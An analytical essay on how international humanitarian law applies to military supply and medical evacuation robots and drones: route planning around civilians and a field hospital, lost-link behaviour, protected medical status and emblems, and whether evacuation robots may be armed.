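Splitting a large load of shells between two robots often won't make civilians safer. One run at 4% with six people within reach produces 0.24 expected exposures, and so do two runs at 4% each with three people within reach. Splitting therefore helps only if it cuts the number of people within reach by more than half. The radius of a blast grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive, so half the shells still endanger about 63% of the area. If people are spread evenly, that area holds 3.8 of the original six, and two runs produce about 0.30 expected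 exposures. Fragments behave differently from blast, and national explosives rules may require a split for other reasons, but an engineer should do this calculation before writing "smaller loads near houses" into the requirements.

### Passing a field hospital

Route C, a third way to the mortar platoon, passes a military field hospital with forty wounded soldiers, ten military medics and two civilian cleaners. The chance of a strike there is 3%, so Route C has 0.06 expected exposures per run if only civilians count and 1.56 if everyone does. With *v* at 1, Route C is better than the route over the fields if only civilians count (0.09 against 0.135), but worse if everyone does (1.59 against 0.135).

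Lawyers have argued over the closely related question of whether an attacker must include wounded enemy soldiers and military medics in the proportionality assessment. Nobody may attack them deliberately, but the rule on proportionality mentions only civilians and civilian objects, and a wounded soldier is still a combatant in law. Several provisions of the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual indicated that the rule leaves out military patients, medics and medical equipment, according to *Wounded Combatants, Military Medical Personnel, and the Dilemma of Collateral Risk* (Corn and Culliver, 2017). The ICRC's 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention takes the opposite view.

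Military ambulances and wards arguably count as civilian objects, because the Protocol treats every object that isn't a military objective as civilian. An ambulance that only carries the wounded makes no effective contribution to military action, so it isn't a military objective even if an army owns it.

The argument for people has to be different, because a medic in uniform isn't a civilian. Supporters of counting harm to military medics rely on the duty to respect and protect the wounded and those who treat them. It would be odd, they say, if that duty forbade shooting one medic but let an attacker ignore ten standing beside a target. They add that the Protocol was meant to give civilian medics the protection military medics already had, so it can hardly have left military medics worse off. The Canadian manual also supports their view, because it includes harm to "protected persons and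 objects", not only to civilians.

Opponents can argue from the text of Article 57 that the drafters deliberately left special protection out of the clause on excessive harm. That clause mentions only civilians, although a few lines earlier the article requires attackers to verify that a target isn't under special protection. Counting the wounded would also be difficult in practice, because wounded soldiers lie wherever there is fighting, and a commander shelling a defended trench can't easily keep track of which defenders are already hurt.

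Corn and Culliver reject both official positions. They think the US manual dismissed the duty to protect the wounded too quickly, and that the ICRC overlooked the ill effects of extending every obligation to them. They use the Martens Clause, an old treaty provision that keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity where no specific rule covers them, to reach a middle position based on precautions, which they find in the manual's 2016 revision. Gillard reports that views on proportionality still differ, but that everyone accepts that attackers must at least take feasible precautions to limit harm to wounded fighters.

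The argument about ambulances is stronger because it follows from a definition. The argument about people depends on putting the Protocol's purpose ahead of its fairly clear wording, and governments that fight many ground wars may keep resisting it.

A supply robot isn't attacking anyone, so its planner doesn't have to settle the dispute, but does have to allow for an enemy who takes the narrower view. Such an enemy might take some care over a strike outside the field hospital without considering whether fifty patients and medics are too many to put at risk. The planner therefore can't assume that the hospital makes the road safe.

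Article 58 mentions only civilians, but the duty to protect the wounded applies separately. A US naval handbook that Jensen quotes goes further, describing a duty to move the wounded, the sick and prisoners of war, as well as civilians, away from likely targets. So the planner should count everyone at the hospital equally, which will mean longer detours. The hospital also needs supplies, so the map should allow robots in to deliver them, provided they carry no ammunition.

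### People in the road

A robot must be able to stop before it hits someone, so its safe speed depends on how far ahead it can detect a person. Suppose a robot is driven remotely, its video and commands are delayed by a total of half a second, and it brakes at 3 metres per second squared. It needs about 8 metres to stop from 20 kilometres an hour, but only 1 metre from 5. These figures are again invented and leave out the driver's reaction time. The legal basis for limiting speed is the duty of constant care. For cargo drones, Article 57(4) adds a duty to take all reasonable precautions in air operations to avoid civilian losses. This should affect where a drone flies while carrying a load it might drop.

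Driving slowly through a village can endanger the people it is meant to protect, because it gives enemy drones more time to find the robot among the houses. A robot clears a 500-metre street in a minute and a half at 20 kilometres an hour, but takes six minutes at 5. A speed limit for the whole village could therefore put more people in danger than it saves. It is better for the robot to slow down only where someone is near its path or could step out unseen, and to use streets where that seldom happens.

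A supply robot may also meet a person who doesn't move out of its way. Anyone who knows that the robot always stops can trap it by standing in the road or leaving a dummy there, and hold it until a drone arrives. But a robot that never stops will eventually kill a child, or someone who is deaf or frozen with fear.

With a human crew, the argument for driving on is that stopping might get the crew killed. An uncrewed robot that stops risks only itself, its load and harm to the people waiting for it. The delay can be serious for a platoon down to its last shells, but it doesn't justify driving over a civilian. Doing so on purpose would be an act of violence, and therefore an attack. The law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians outright, and the robot is meant never to attack anyone. Using it to run over an enemy soldier, whom the force could lawfully attack, would make it a weapon, which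 needs a different specification and a different legal review.

So the requirement not to drive into people needs no override and no formula for weighing harm to them against the value of the delivery. But a loaded robot is a military objective, and Article 58 still applies, so it should not remain stopped in a crowd. After stopping, it should sound a warning and alert its operator. If the road is still blocked after, say, thirty seconds, it should back away at walking pace to the last open ground it passed, as long as nobody is behind it, and look for another route.

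Some robots will still fall into enemy hands. An army can limit the damage by locking the cargo box, erasing the stored map, and not sending everything a platoon needs on a single robot. A self-destruct charge would keep the shells from the enemy but endanger the people the robot had stopped for.

### When the link fails

Jamming or a broken fibre-optic cable can leave the robot without a driver at any point on the route. Stopping is the simplest response and the easiest to test, but it may leave the robot outside a school for hours. Driving on may save the delivery, provided the software can reliably detect people on its own. Going back takes the robot over ground it has already crossed, though people may have moved onto it since.

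A stored map, like the one the Lava regiment's robot followed near Kharkiv, makes the last two options more realistic. But that robot still had an operator, who drove it part of the way. Nobody can take over a robot that has lost its link, so it must be able to detect a person and stop by itself.

The planner can prepare for a lost link by marking waiting places along the route, away from houses and off any road that ambulances use. The robot would then drive slowly to the nearest one it can reach without passing through an inhabited area, wait there for a set time, and return the way it came. If its software can't detect people well enough, it must instead stop where it is. Such a robot can't use any route where a sudden stop would be dangerous, so it may have to cross fields even when a route through a village otherwise seems better.

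No treaty article mentions a lost link, so the requirement rests on the duty of constant care, which still applies when the radio fails, and on Article 58(c). An enemy who works out where the robots wait can mine those places, so the planner has to keep changing them. Some robots will never regain their link. Before each run, someone must be assigned to recover the robot if that happens, or at least to warn the nearest village, because 200 kilograms of mortar shells in a ditch will attract children.

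## Medical robots: how protected status is gained and lost

An enemy may destroy a supply robot but must leave an identical one alone if its owner has set it aside for carrying the wounded. This specific protection begins with the owner's decision, and the robot can lose it by carrying even one crate of ammunition.

### From assignment to loss

Article 35 of the First Geneva Convention protects army ambulances. The parties to a conflict must respect and protect transports of the wounded or of medical equipment in the same way as mobile medical units, which Article 19 prohibits attacking. Article 21 of Protocol I applies the same rule to all medical vehicles, military or civilian.

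Under Article 8 of the ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a vehicle is a medical transport if its side has assigned it to medical transport alone and a competent authority on that side controls it. Gillard reports general agreement that this definition also covers civil wars and is customary law, so it probably binds American forces too.

A robot assigned exclusively to medical transport may carry only the wounded and sick, medical and religious personnel, and medical equipment and supplies. It may take blood and bandages forward, but not a platoon's rations. The assignment may be permanent (for an indefinite period) or temporary (for a limited period in which the robot does nothing else).

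The authority must keep control for as long as the vehicle operates. For a military robot, that authority is the relevant branch of the armed forces. Gillard found no examples of how such authorities had supervised medical vehicles in wartime. Control here means deciding what the robot is used for, so losing the radio link probably doesn't end it. It would be a bigger problem if a driver could send the robot to fetch mortar bombs without asking anyone.

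The army can then mark the robot with the distinctive emblem, whose use Article 39 of the First Convention puts under the direction of the competent military authority. The emblem shows that the robot is protected, but the protection doesn't depend on it.

The enemy may not attack a protected medical robot and must take feasible measures to let it work. But enemy soldiers may stop and search it, or send it by another road, as long as they don't delay patients without good reason. If the robot is destroyed while passing an ammunition dump that the enemy is lawfully bombing, its loss isn't necessarily a violation.

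Under Article 21 of the First Convention, a medical unit loses its protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian duties, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Article 13 of the Protocol applies the same test to civilian units. Gillard counts any military use as harmful, including moving ammunition or able-bodied fighters and gathering information about enemy troops. Side effects of real medical work don't count as harmful. A robot may block a tank's path while loading a casualty, but its driver may not park it there to stop the tank.

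Even after a harmful act, protection ends only once the enemy has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the misuse has continued. A robot has nobody aboard to hear a warning, but Gillard lists others who could receive one, such as the vehicle's managers or the authority that assigned it. The time limit can be very short if someone is using an ambulance to attack, but the enemy should usually let a vehicle carrying both wounded people and weapons finish its journey. Gillard found hardly any warnings in recent wars, and no reports of any before attacks on medical facilities in Ukraine. Engineers should provide a way to receive warnings but shouldn't rely on the enemy to send them.

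Losing specific protection doesn't automatically make the robot a lawful target. If a platoon charges its radios from the battery of a parked evacuation robot, that is probably a harmful act, but it may contribute too little to the fighting to make the robot a military objective. Some lawyers dispute this distinction, arguing that any act that forfeits specific protection also makes the robot a military objective. Any patients aboard keep their own protection either way.

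The treaties don't explain how a vehicle regains protection. Gillard argues that a vehicle should lose protection only for as long as the harmful act lasts, but that repeated misuse could justify asking for more than an end to the act before protection returns. If one hospital's ambulances regularly carry weapons, soldiers will start to distrust and search all of them.

### Vehicle, equipment or medic

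Rego (2026), in *An Ethical Consideration of Medical Drones in Wartime*, concludes that a medical drone, on the ground or in the air, is more like a thing than a person. It resembles a person in that it performs actions with no driver inside, but it has no will of its own and no obvious claim to dignity. Rego compares it to the medical material in Article 33 of the First Convention, or the vehicles and aircraft in Articles 35 and 36. The Protocol supports this view, since it defines medical personnel as persons.

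Whether a medical robot is classed as material or as a vehicle matters after capture. An enemy who captures the material of a mobile medical unit must reserve it for the wounded and may not intentionally destroy it. An enemy who captures a medical vehicle must care for the patients inside, but can then treat the vehicle like other captured equipment. A robot that carries casualties is a vehicle, so the enemy could soon use it to carry shells after removing the emblem. A robot that only fetches instruments inside an aid post is better classed as material.

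The Protocol defines medical aircraft as any medical transports by air and doesn't mention a pilot, so medical flights are hardly affected by the difficulty of classing drones in other parts of the law. Watkin (2025), in *Drone Warfare*, asks whether some drones would be better categorised as missiles or weapons than as aircraft, because the rules on air warfare are still based largely on early twentieth-century concepts.

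### The person at the controls

The Protocol's definition of medical personnel includes people assigned exclusively to the "operation or administration of medical transports". It does not require the operator to be on board, so a soldier whose only job is to drive evacuation robots remotely from a cellar ten kilometres away should qualify. Article 24 of the First Convention also protects, in all circumstances, medical personnel exclusively engaged in transporting the wounded.

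Rego compares the operator to an auxiliary stretcher-bearer under Article 25, which covers soldiers with special training who do medical work when the need arises. The comparison suits someone who flies bombers on some days and evacuates casualties on others, but the protection is weaker than for full-time medical personnel. It applies only if these soldiers are doing medical work when they meet the enemy or fall into enemy hands, and an enemy who has found an operator's aerial can't tell whether the operator is flying a bomber or evacuating casualties at the time. The ICRC explains in its casebook that auxiliary personnel become prisoners of war if captured, though the captor employs them on medical tasks as needed.

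Rego proposes that medical units have dedicated operators who take no part in destruction or reconnaissance. Unlike a sniper and a stretcher-bearer, the pilots of explosive and medical drones need nearly the same skills, so only their assignment separates them. Rego accepts that sharing operators is more efficient, but argues that armies that share them should go without the special protection.

The efficiency objection is serious. If a brigade runs twenty supply loads a day and, in line with the National Guard's figures, evacuates one casualty for every sixty loads, it needs one evacuation every three days. If each evacuation takes three hours, a dedicated operator would be at the controls for three hours out of seventy-two, and few commanders short of pilots would agree to that. One crew serving ten such brigades would be busy for about ten hours a day, but it would need long-range links,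 which rules out fibre-optic cable.

A fixed tour of duty is another way to share pilots. The ICRC's *Requirement to provide medical care to one's own forces* discusses a similar problem with doctors who split their time between public hospitals and private practice, and raises the question of whether lawyers must revive the "rather moribund notion of temporary medical personnel". The Protocol's wording would let an army assign a pilot exclusively to evacuation for a month. It sets no minimum period, so a one-hour assignment might also qualify, but the enemy would have little reason to believe that such an assignment was genuine. American forces can't rely on the Protocol as a treaty, so their part-time operators would be safer with the training that Article 25 requires.

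Dedicated operators also pose a problem if they are captured. Under Articles 28 and 30 of the First Convention, the enemy may retain permanent medical personnel only as far as prisoners of war need their care, and must otherwise send them home when it can. The enemy would find it hard to justify keeping an operator who can steer a drone but can't nurse anyone. But captors will know that the operator could be flying bombers a week after returning.

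So Rego's proposal works best with crews that a higher headquarters pools and assigns for weeks at a time. These crews should work away from the pilots of armed drones, because those pilots are lawful targets and the enemy may bomb their dugout.

### Drones under the rules for medical aircraft

States wrote stricter rules for medical aircraft than for ambulances. The older rule, Article 36 of the First Convention, protects only flights whose height, time and route both sides have agreed on. Protocol I relaxes this requirement, depending on who controls the ground below.

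| Where the drone flies | First Convention, Article 36 | Protocol I, Articles 25 to 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Over its own side's territory, away from the front | Agreement needed | No agreement needed, though notifying the enemy is safer |
| Over the contact zone on its own side, or where control is unclear | Agreement needed | Flies at its own risk without agreement, but the enemy must respect it once they recognise it |
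| Over enemy-held territory | Forbidden without agreement | Agreement needed; a drone that strays must identify itself, and the enemy must try to order it to land before attacking |

The contact zone is where the forward troops of the two sides meet, especially where they are exposed to direct fire from the ground. Most casualties who need a drone are likely to be there.

**Agreed flights.** A request for agreement must give the number of aircraft, their flight plans and how the enemy can identify them. A drone that navigates by camera may leave its planned route to steer around trees and smoke. If it has lost satellite positioning, it estimates its location by matching the ground to stored images, which can also put it off course. The parties should therefore agree on a corridor rather than a single line. If the navigation error could be 80 metres, the software should turn the drone back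 at least 80 metres before the corridor's edge.

**Orders to land.** Over enemy territory, or where control is unclear, the enemy may order a medical aircraft to land for inspection, and Article 30 requires it to obey. Greenwood (2022), on an ICRC-hosted blog, points out that small consumer drones have no pilot to answer a radio call and no way to relay it. An army can fit a receiver to a bigger machine, but anyone with a transmitter could then try to seize the patient by faking an order. The order should go to the operator, who decides whether it is genuine. If the patient is hanging from a sling, the drone must set them down gently before it lands. Jamming that keeps attack drones away could also block the order.

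**Cameras.** Article 28 forbids using medical aircraft to collect or transmit intelligence, and forbids them to carry equipment intended for that purpose. Greenwood warns that a party could treat a drone's ordinary navigation sensors as intelligence equipment. The same paragraph of Article 28 partly addresses this by permitting equipment "intended solely to facilitate navigation, communication, or identification". A fixed wide-angle camera for avoiding trees fits that wording well, but the zoom and thermal cameras of a converted bomber do not, because "solely" excludes equipment with a second purpose.

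The exception covers what the drone carries but does not permit anyone to exploit the camera's images. If the drone films an enemy trench on its way to a casualty and the operator reports the trench to the artillery, the operator is using the drone to gather intelligence. The video should therefore go only to the medical crew. Whether to record it is a harder choice, because a recording could prove that a flight was purely medical but would also be useful intelligence on enemy positions. One compromise is to encrypt the recording and let only the medical authority open it after an incident.

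**Searching for the wounded.** In the contact zone and over enemy territory, a medical aircraft may not search for casualties unless the enemy has agreed. According to *The Juridical Status of Medical Aircraft Under the Conventional Laws of War*, early planners expected different rules for searching and evacuation, because anyone in the air could observe the battlefield. A drone sent to known coordinates is collecting a casualty, and using its camera to find the soldier within the last thirty metres is arguably part of landing. But the drone is searching if the soldier has crawled off and it starts to sweep the field.

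Under this limit, the casualty-finding drones in DARPA's competition would need the enemy's consent to do their main job near the front as protected aircraft. An army can still search with an ordinary reconnaissance drone, as Ukrainian crews do when they check a route, but it can't claim medical protection for that drone. The limit doesn't apply to ground robots.

**Secret codes.** Article 34 of the Second Geneva Convention forbids hospital ships to possess or use a secret code for their communications, so that an enemy who listens in can check that they pass on no intelligence. Under Article 23 of the Protocol, other medical craft lose protection under the conditions in Article 34, whether they are at sea or on rivers and lakes. So the ban arguably applies to a robot boat carrying casualties across a river. No similar ban covers land vehicles or aircraft.

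Without encryption, the enemy could endanger a robot's patient by watching its video, following it to the aid post or taking over its controls. A reasonable design encrypts the control link and the video, and broadcasts an open signal that identifies the robot as medical. For boats, even this design conflicts with the literal wording of the law, so an army should get a legal opinion and, if possible, the enemy's agreement before relying on the boats' protected status.

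### Shells out, casualty back

Suppose a robot delivers 250 kilograms of mortar shells to a platoon. As the soldiers unload it, one of them is badly wounded in the leg. The empty robot is about to drive ten kilometres to the rear, and the platoon must decide whether to send the wounded soldier back on it. The brigade that sent its ammunition robot to fetch wounded civilians faced much the same choice.

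| Medical assignment | Journey out | Journey back | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Protected, but can take only medical supplies | Protected | Another robot must bring the shells |
| Temporary, starting after unloading | Lawful target | Protected if it does only medical work until the assignment ends | The enemy may have just watched it deliver shells |
| None | Lawful target | The robot is still a lawful target, but the casualty isn't | Safety depends on what the enemy sees and chooses to do |

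A robot permanently assigned to medical work has the clearest protection. Rego cites a price of about $34,000 for a ground robot of the kind used for evacuation, which most armies can afford, and the robot can carry blood and dressings on its way to the casualty. But it has to come from the rear, and at eight kilometres an hour it would arrive 75 minutes after the call, by which time a soldier who is bleeding heavily may have died.

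Temporarily assigning the robot to medical work for the return trip seems lawful. The Protocol sets no minimum period, and carrying shells beforehand isn't a harmful act by a medical vehicle, because the robot wasn't one yet. In practice, though, an enemy drone pilot who has followed the robot all morning sees ammunition go out and something come back under a blanket. If the robot changes status six times a day, the pilot will soon stop believing that any robot is medical, including those that never carry shells.

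A lawyer might argue that the return trip is protected even without an assignment, because Article 35 of the First Convention covers "transports of wounded and sick" without using the word "exclusively", which Article 36 uses for aircraft. But this argument conflicts with the narrower definition in the Protocol, which most lawyers now accept as customary law.

Without that argument, an unassigned robot remains military equipment. The wounded soldier it carries can't fight and is hors de combat under Article 41 of the Protocol, so nobody may attack him or her. A pilot who sees the casualty must at least take feasible precautions, and can often wait until the robot has unloaded, since destroying the robot a few hours later would bring nearly the same military gain.

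An army should use permanently assigned robots for evacuations it can plan, and make any temporary assignment last at least a full day. In an emergency, if a medic judges that waiting is more dangerous than the trip, a supply robot should still take the casualty, but without displaying the emblem or claiming protection. Soldiers must first remove all ammunition from the robot, because an army that carries the wounded alongside ammunition is failing in its duty to protect them.

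### Evacuation under fire in Ukraine

Russian forces attack evacuation robots with FPV drones and artillery, and Murdoch describes an evacuation that took four robots. Whether such an attack is unlawful depends on how the robot is used and what the attacker knew. Deliberately attacking a robot that its army uses only for casualties is a violation if the attacker recognises it as such. But many Ukrainian robots also haul ammunition, so a pilot who sees an empty robot driving forward may reasonably believe it is a supply robot.

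Armour can make an evacuation robot harder to recognise. A closed capsule like the one that saved the soldier stranded for 33 days stops fragments, but it also hides the patient from a pilot who might hold fire on seeing them. Marking the lid with the protective emblem could help, but an army may do this only if it has assigned the robot to medical work.

In October 2026 Ukrainian forces evacuated a wounded soldier by air in the Kharkiv region because there were too many mines and enemy drones for ground robots to reach him (Mukhina, 2026, *This is a historic event*). He had spent 491 days at the position before a munition dropped by a drone wounded him (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Last-Hope Evacuation*). A modified six-rotor drone weighing 98 kilograms carried 130 kilograms using a special sling and winch (Szondy, 2026, *Ukrainian hexacopter drone executes world-first aerial medevac*). The load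 could have swung and tipped the drone over, so the manufacturer and the soldiers devised a way to prevent this and tested it on a range first (h.ua). The soldier survived. *Aerial Drones Appear To Be Picking Up Wounded Off The Battlefield* (Newdick, 2026) says the evacuation "would be a world first".

The drone was a heavy bomber flown by an operator from the soldier's own mechanised brigade. The army could still have protected both by assigning them to medical work for that operation, and the same company's drones have carried humanitarian aid to occupied Oleshky. Without such an assignment, the drone was a lawful target and the operator was an ordinary combatant.

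Even with an assignment, the drone would have flown over the contact zone at its own risk unless Russia had agreed to the flight. Russian troops would still have had to respect it once they recognised it as medical. That is a lot to expect of soldiers who know this type of drone as a night bomber, although a person hanging underneath is a strong clue. Other units covered the flight with artillery and electronic warfare. Their fire doesn't make the rescue a harmful act, but using the rescue drone's camera to help aim it would.

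### Marking or hiding

Armies don't have to mark every medical robot. Article 18 of the Protocol provides for marking with the consent of the competent authority, which can refuse. Armies sometimes leave medical posts near the front unmarked to avoid revealing camouflaged positions. After a series of Taliban attacks on medical vehicles and staff, Danish forces in Afghanistan recommended that medics go without the emblem. Rego would make the emblem a minimum condition for protecting a medical drone, which is stricter than the law.

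Suppose enemy pilots spot 30% of unmarked evacuation robots and attack 90% of those they spot, so 27% of the robots are attacked. A large red cross on a white panel raises the share they spot to 40%. Marking then makes the robot safer only if more than a quarter of the pilots who would otherwise have attacked hold their fire because of it. These figures are invented, but an army can estimate the real ones from its own losses. If some pilots seek out the emblem, marking will make things worse.

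The emblem must also be visible. Greenwood doubts that anyone could see one on a fast-moving 570-gram drone. A ground robot has more room for it, but dust or a poor video link can still hide it. The Protocol also allows light and radio signals, though an attack pilot watching a single camera may never receive them. Software that recognises emblems could help, but it has its own problems.

Hiding causes problems in the longer term. If no medical robot carries the emblem, even a careful enemy can't spare them, and an army that complains about attacks will struggle to prove that the attackers knew the robots were medical. The same argument is going on over medical evacuation helicopters. Some in the American military want to remove their red crosses and arm them, or to stop having dedicated aircraft at all. *For Humanity's Sake, Keep Red Crosses on Medevac Helicopters*, published in War on the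 Rocks, argues that both steps are dangerous.

Medical robots should therefore display the emblem by default wherever there is evidence that the enemy sometimes respects it. A commander could lawfully order the emblem hidden in one sector for a limited time, after comparing losses of marked and unmarked robots. It is never lawful to put the emblem on a supply robot.

### Requirements for an evacuation robot

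The time limits below are examples of army policy, since the treaties set none.

| Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|
| The mission software accepts a medical mission only with a recorded assignment that names the authority, the start and the end. | Protocol Article 8; the record itself is policy |
| During the assignment the robot carries only patients, medical or religious personnel, and medical equipment and supplies. Someone checks the load before each departure. | Protocol Article 8; First Convention Article 21 |
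| A temporary assignment lasts at least 24 hours. | Policy |
| A supply robot may take a casualty in an emergency if a medic approves, all ammunition is off and no emblem is showing. | Duty to protect the wounded; policy |
| The emblem shows only during an assignment and with the authority's consent. The driver can't turn it on alone. | First Convention Article 39; Protocol Article 18 |
| Video goes only to the medical crew. The robot has no connection to targeting systems. | Protocol Article 28 for aircraft; the ban on harmful acts for ground robots |
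| A medical drone stays inside any agreed corridor, and doesn't search in the contact zone or over enemy territory without agreement. | Protocol Articles 26 to 29 |
| A medical drone can receive an order to land, and can set down its patient and land within two minutes. | Protocol Article 30; the time is policy |
| The hull shows a radio frequency or telephone number for warnings, and someone monitors it during every mission. | First Convention Article 21; the method is policy |
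| Operators do only medical work for a tour of at least a month, carry medical identity cards and work away from combat crews. | Protocol Article 8 and First Convention Article 40; the length is policy |
| The control link is encrypted, and a separate open signal identifies the robot. The authority can turn that signal off. | Policy; medical boats need separate legal advice |
| After any suspected harmful act, the robot leaves medical service until the authority has investigated and assigned it again. | Policy, since the treaties don't cover recovery |

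## Whether an evacuation robot may carry arms

An army medic may carry a rifle on the way to a casualty without losing any legal protection. Enemy forces attack evacuation robots, so some armies will want to arm the robot that replaces the medic. The Geneva Conventions don't mention robots, so whether an armed robot would have the same protection depends on how far the rule for armed medics applies to machines.

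### What the rule allows

Article 22 of the First Geneva Convention (1949) lists conditions that don't deprive a medical unit of its protection. Its staff may carry arms and use them to defend themselves or the wounded in their charge. If the unit has no armed orderlies, it may rely on sentries or an escort. The same conditions apply to ambulances.

Medics need this permission because the enemy may not fire on them and will respect that rule only if medics stay out of the fighting. Ordinary soldiers may fire on enemy soldiers anyway, so they don't need it.

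Retter (2024), in *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield*, summarises the limits on medics' use of force in the ICRC's 2016 commentary. Medics may use force only against unlawful violence. They may not fire to avoid capture, to prevent the enemy from checking that their work is really medical, or to hold off troops advancing to take the area. An armed medic must therefore let an enemy patrol search the ambulance and, if the patrol chooses, take it away with everyone inside.

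Lawyers disagree about how powerful the weapons may be. The Protocol lets civilian medical staff carry "light individual weapons", and the ICRC's commentary applies the same limit to military medics, so a unit with a machine gun that needs a crew would lose its specific protection. *Critique of ICRC's 2016 Commentary to Geneva Convention I* (Mull, 2016) calls this a mistake. Mull, a former US Marine Corps lawyer, points out that Article 22 limits what medics may use weapons for, but not the size of those weapons. A field hospital might need a .50-calibre machine gun to stop a truck bomb, and owning one does the enemy no harm until someone misuses it. Mull concedes that heavy weapons may still be bad policy because they can confuse the enemy about who is protected. The ICRC's *Introducing the second multi-blog series on the updated Geneva Conventions Commentaries* (2017) presents the whole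 subject as open to debate, including whether an armed transport may still show the emblem.

Even a small gun fits the ICRC's wording badly if it is bolted to a robot, since no individual carries it. On Mull's reading, the mounting doesn't matter, and the lawyer would ask who fires the gun and why.

### The case for arming the robot

Retter, who drafts legislation for the Scottish Government, argues that evacuation robots should carry small arms and decide for themselves when to fire. The argument has five steps:

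1. Some forces attack medics and the wounded unlawfully, and they will attack robots too. The law already allows for this by letting medics carry weapons.
2. A disabled robot can't help anyone.
3. The Convention protects medics between patients and ambulances with nobody aboard. Its protection therefore rests on the care they will give later as well as on any life at risk now.
4. A robot that defends itself preserves that future care, so it may use force even though it has no life of its own to save.
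5. A patient does have a life to save, and may be too badly hurt to defend it. The Convention also obliges forces to protect the wounded. The case for letting a robot defend its patient is therefore stronger than the case for letting it defend itself.

Retter adds several safeguards. The robot could wait until someone fired at it, and would need to be highly certain that the attack was unlawful. It would try warnings and non-lethal means first, and could place itself between the patient and the gunfire. It can wait because it has no drive to preserve itself and can survive more hits than a person.

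The robot would also have to defend patients against its own side, for example if soldiers tried to kill a wounded prisoner on its stretcher. Retter accepts that armies may not want to develop a machine that could shoot their own troops, but replies that human medics have the same duty.

Retter also does not want such robots in service yet. Armies should keep using people and unarmed robots until the technology works well enough, and before they deploy an armed robot, somebody must accept responsibility for its use of force.

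### What a gun would protect against

Unlawful attacks do happen. Jourdan (2026), in *When loss of protection does not permit attack*, cites a coalition of health and human rights groups that counted 1,111 incidents that damaged or destroyed health facilities in 2024. That figure doesn't separate lawful strikes from unlawful ones, but few people would dispute Retter's first step.

The second step is also true, but it does little to justify a gun. Mines, artillery and drones are the main dangers to evacuation robots in Ukraine, and a rifle is useless against the first two. Armour did more for the soldier stranded for 33 days than a rifle could have. A gun would be most useful against soldiers on foot, but they might just as easily be coming to search or capture the robot rather than attack it.

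Retter's argument works better for a weapon that can hit only drones. An explosive drone diving at a robot is attacking it, not trying to inspect it, and shooting the drone down need not kill anyone. A net launcher would be easier to justify than a gun, whose stray bullets could hit people nearby. A jammer is harder to classify. If it disrupts only the drone about to hit the patient, it looks like defence, but if it also cuts off enemy radios over a wide area, the enemy could reasonably call it a harmful act. An army should get a separate legal opinion on each device.

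### Whose self-defence it is

Article 22 allows "personnel" to be armed. Under Article 28 of the Protocol, a medical aircraft may carry only weapons taken from the wounded and the light individual weapons that "medical personnel on board" need to defend themselves and their patients. An evacuation drone has no medical personnel on board, so under the Protocol it can't carry a gun and remain a protected medical aircraft.

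The rules for ground vehicles don't include the words "on board", so they may cover a remote driver whose only assignment is medical work. The patient is arguably in that driver's charge. If an enemy soldier started shooting the patient and the driver fired the robot's gun to stop the attack, the driver would be doing roughly what Article 22 describes. This is a better argument than Retter's, because a human decides to fire.

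It covers only trips with a patient aboard, however. On an empty run there is nobody to defend, because the driver is safe in a cellar ten kilometres away, so the case for firing depends on the care the robot might give later. Retter is right that the enemy must spare an empty ambulance. But the law also protects stretchers and bandages, and it doesn't follow that a machine may shoot someone to save them. Retter could answer that the sentries in Article 22 guard the whole unit, including its equipment. Sentries are people, though, and little future care is at stake, because robots on active sectors don't last long and another can often make the remaining trips.

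### Telling an attack from a capture

Suppose three enemy soldiers run towards a robot carrying a casualty. They may intend to kill the casualty, take the casualty prisoner, search the robot for ammunition, or run past it to the next trench. A medic could lawfully fire only in the first case. In all four cases the soldiers carry rifles and may be shouting or firing at someone else. Retter acknowledges that poor video and background noise could lead a robot to mistake an attempt to communicate for a threat.

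Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 such meetings are unlawful attacks and 90 are searches, captures or advances. Software that judges 95% of each group correctly would fire in 9.5 of the attacks and 4.5 of the other meetings, so almost a third of the times it fired, it would be shooting at people it had no right to stop. To reduce that share to 1% without missing more attacks, it could misjudge only about one in a thousand of the other meetings.

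Jourdan quotes the ICRC's commentary, which lists firing at the enemy for reasons other than individual self-defence as an act harmful to the enemy. A robot that mistakenly shot at a search party could therefore put its specific protection at risk.

Having the robot wait for the enemy to fire first would prevent many mistakes, but incoming fire doesn't prove that an attack is unlawful. The enemy may be aiming at the soldiers who have just loaded the casualty, and those soldiers are lawful targets. The enemy may also have mistaken the robot for one that carries shells.

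Waiting for an enemy to fire first also works worst when a gun is most justified, because an enemy who wants to kill the casualty may do so with the first shot. The robot may be able to absorb several bullets, but the patient can't. The robot could shield someone lying on the ground, but it can't get between a gunman and a patient strapped to its deck.

Retter replies that a robot only has to do better than people, who also misread situations and may ignore evidence that contradicts their first impression. That standard is fair, and a robot free of fear might eventually meet it. But Retter relies on expected improvements in sensors and software, and the test would have to include searches and captures as well as attacks.

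A visible gun creates a further danger, because both sides in Ukraine also use ground robots for combat. A drone pilot who sees a barrel may mistake the evacuation robot for one of those and attack at once. The patient it carries has legal protection of their own, but this does little to prevent an attack by a pilot who believes the robot is a weapon.

### The dispute over medical helicopters

The American military has had a similar argument about helicopters. In Afghanistan, the US Army flew unarmed medical evacuation helicopters marked with red crosses, while the US Air Force and the British evacuated casualties in armed helicopters without the emblem.

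In September 2011 a roadside bomb in Kandahar province severed three of Specialist Chazray Clark's limbs. The pickup zone was dangerous, so the Army's evacuation helicopter had to wait for an armed escort before going in. Salon's *Soldier's Death Sparks Debate Over Arming Medevacs* (2012) reports that Clark reached hospital 59 minutes after the call and did not survive. It was unclear whether the delay contributed to his death.

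Michael Yon, a writer who filmed the rescue, said an armed medical helicopter could have had Clark in the air within 12 minutes of the call. PJ Media's *Unarmed Army MEDEVACs Cost Lives* (2011) describes the Air Force's rescue helicopters, each with two .50-calibre machine guns, as unburdened by the red cross. Other critics noted that helicopters already flew in pairs in Afghanistan, and argued that if both had guns, neither would need an escort and both could pick up patients.

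The Army replied that guns, ammunition and gunners would add about 600 pounds (270 kilograms) to each helicopter, leaving less capacity for patients and making it harder to fly at high altitude. According to figures it gave Salon, 167 missions for the most badly wounded took over an hour in 2011. Nine of those were late because the helicopters were waiting for an armed escort, and the Army said the delay made no difference to any of the patients.

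An evacuation pilot who spoke anonymously disputed the point about capacity, because the single medic aboard can treat only one patient at a time.

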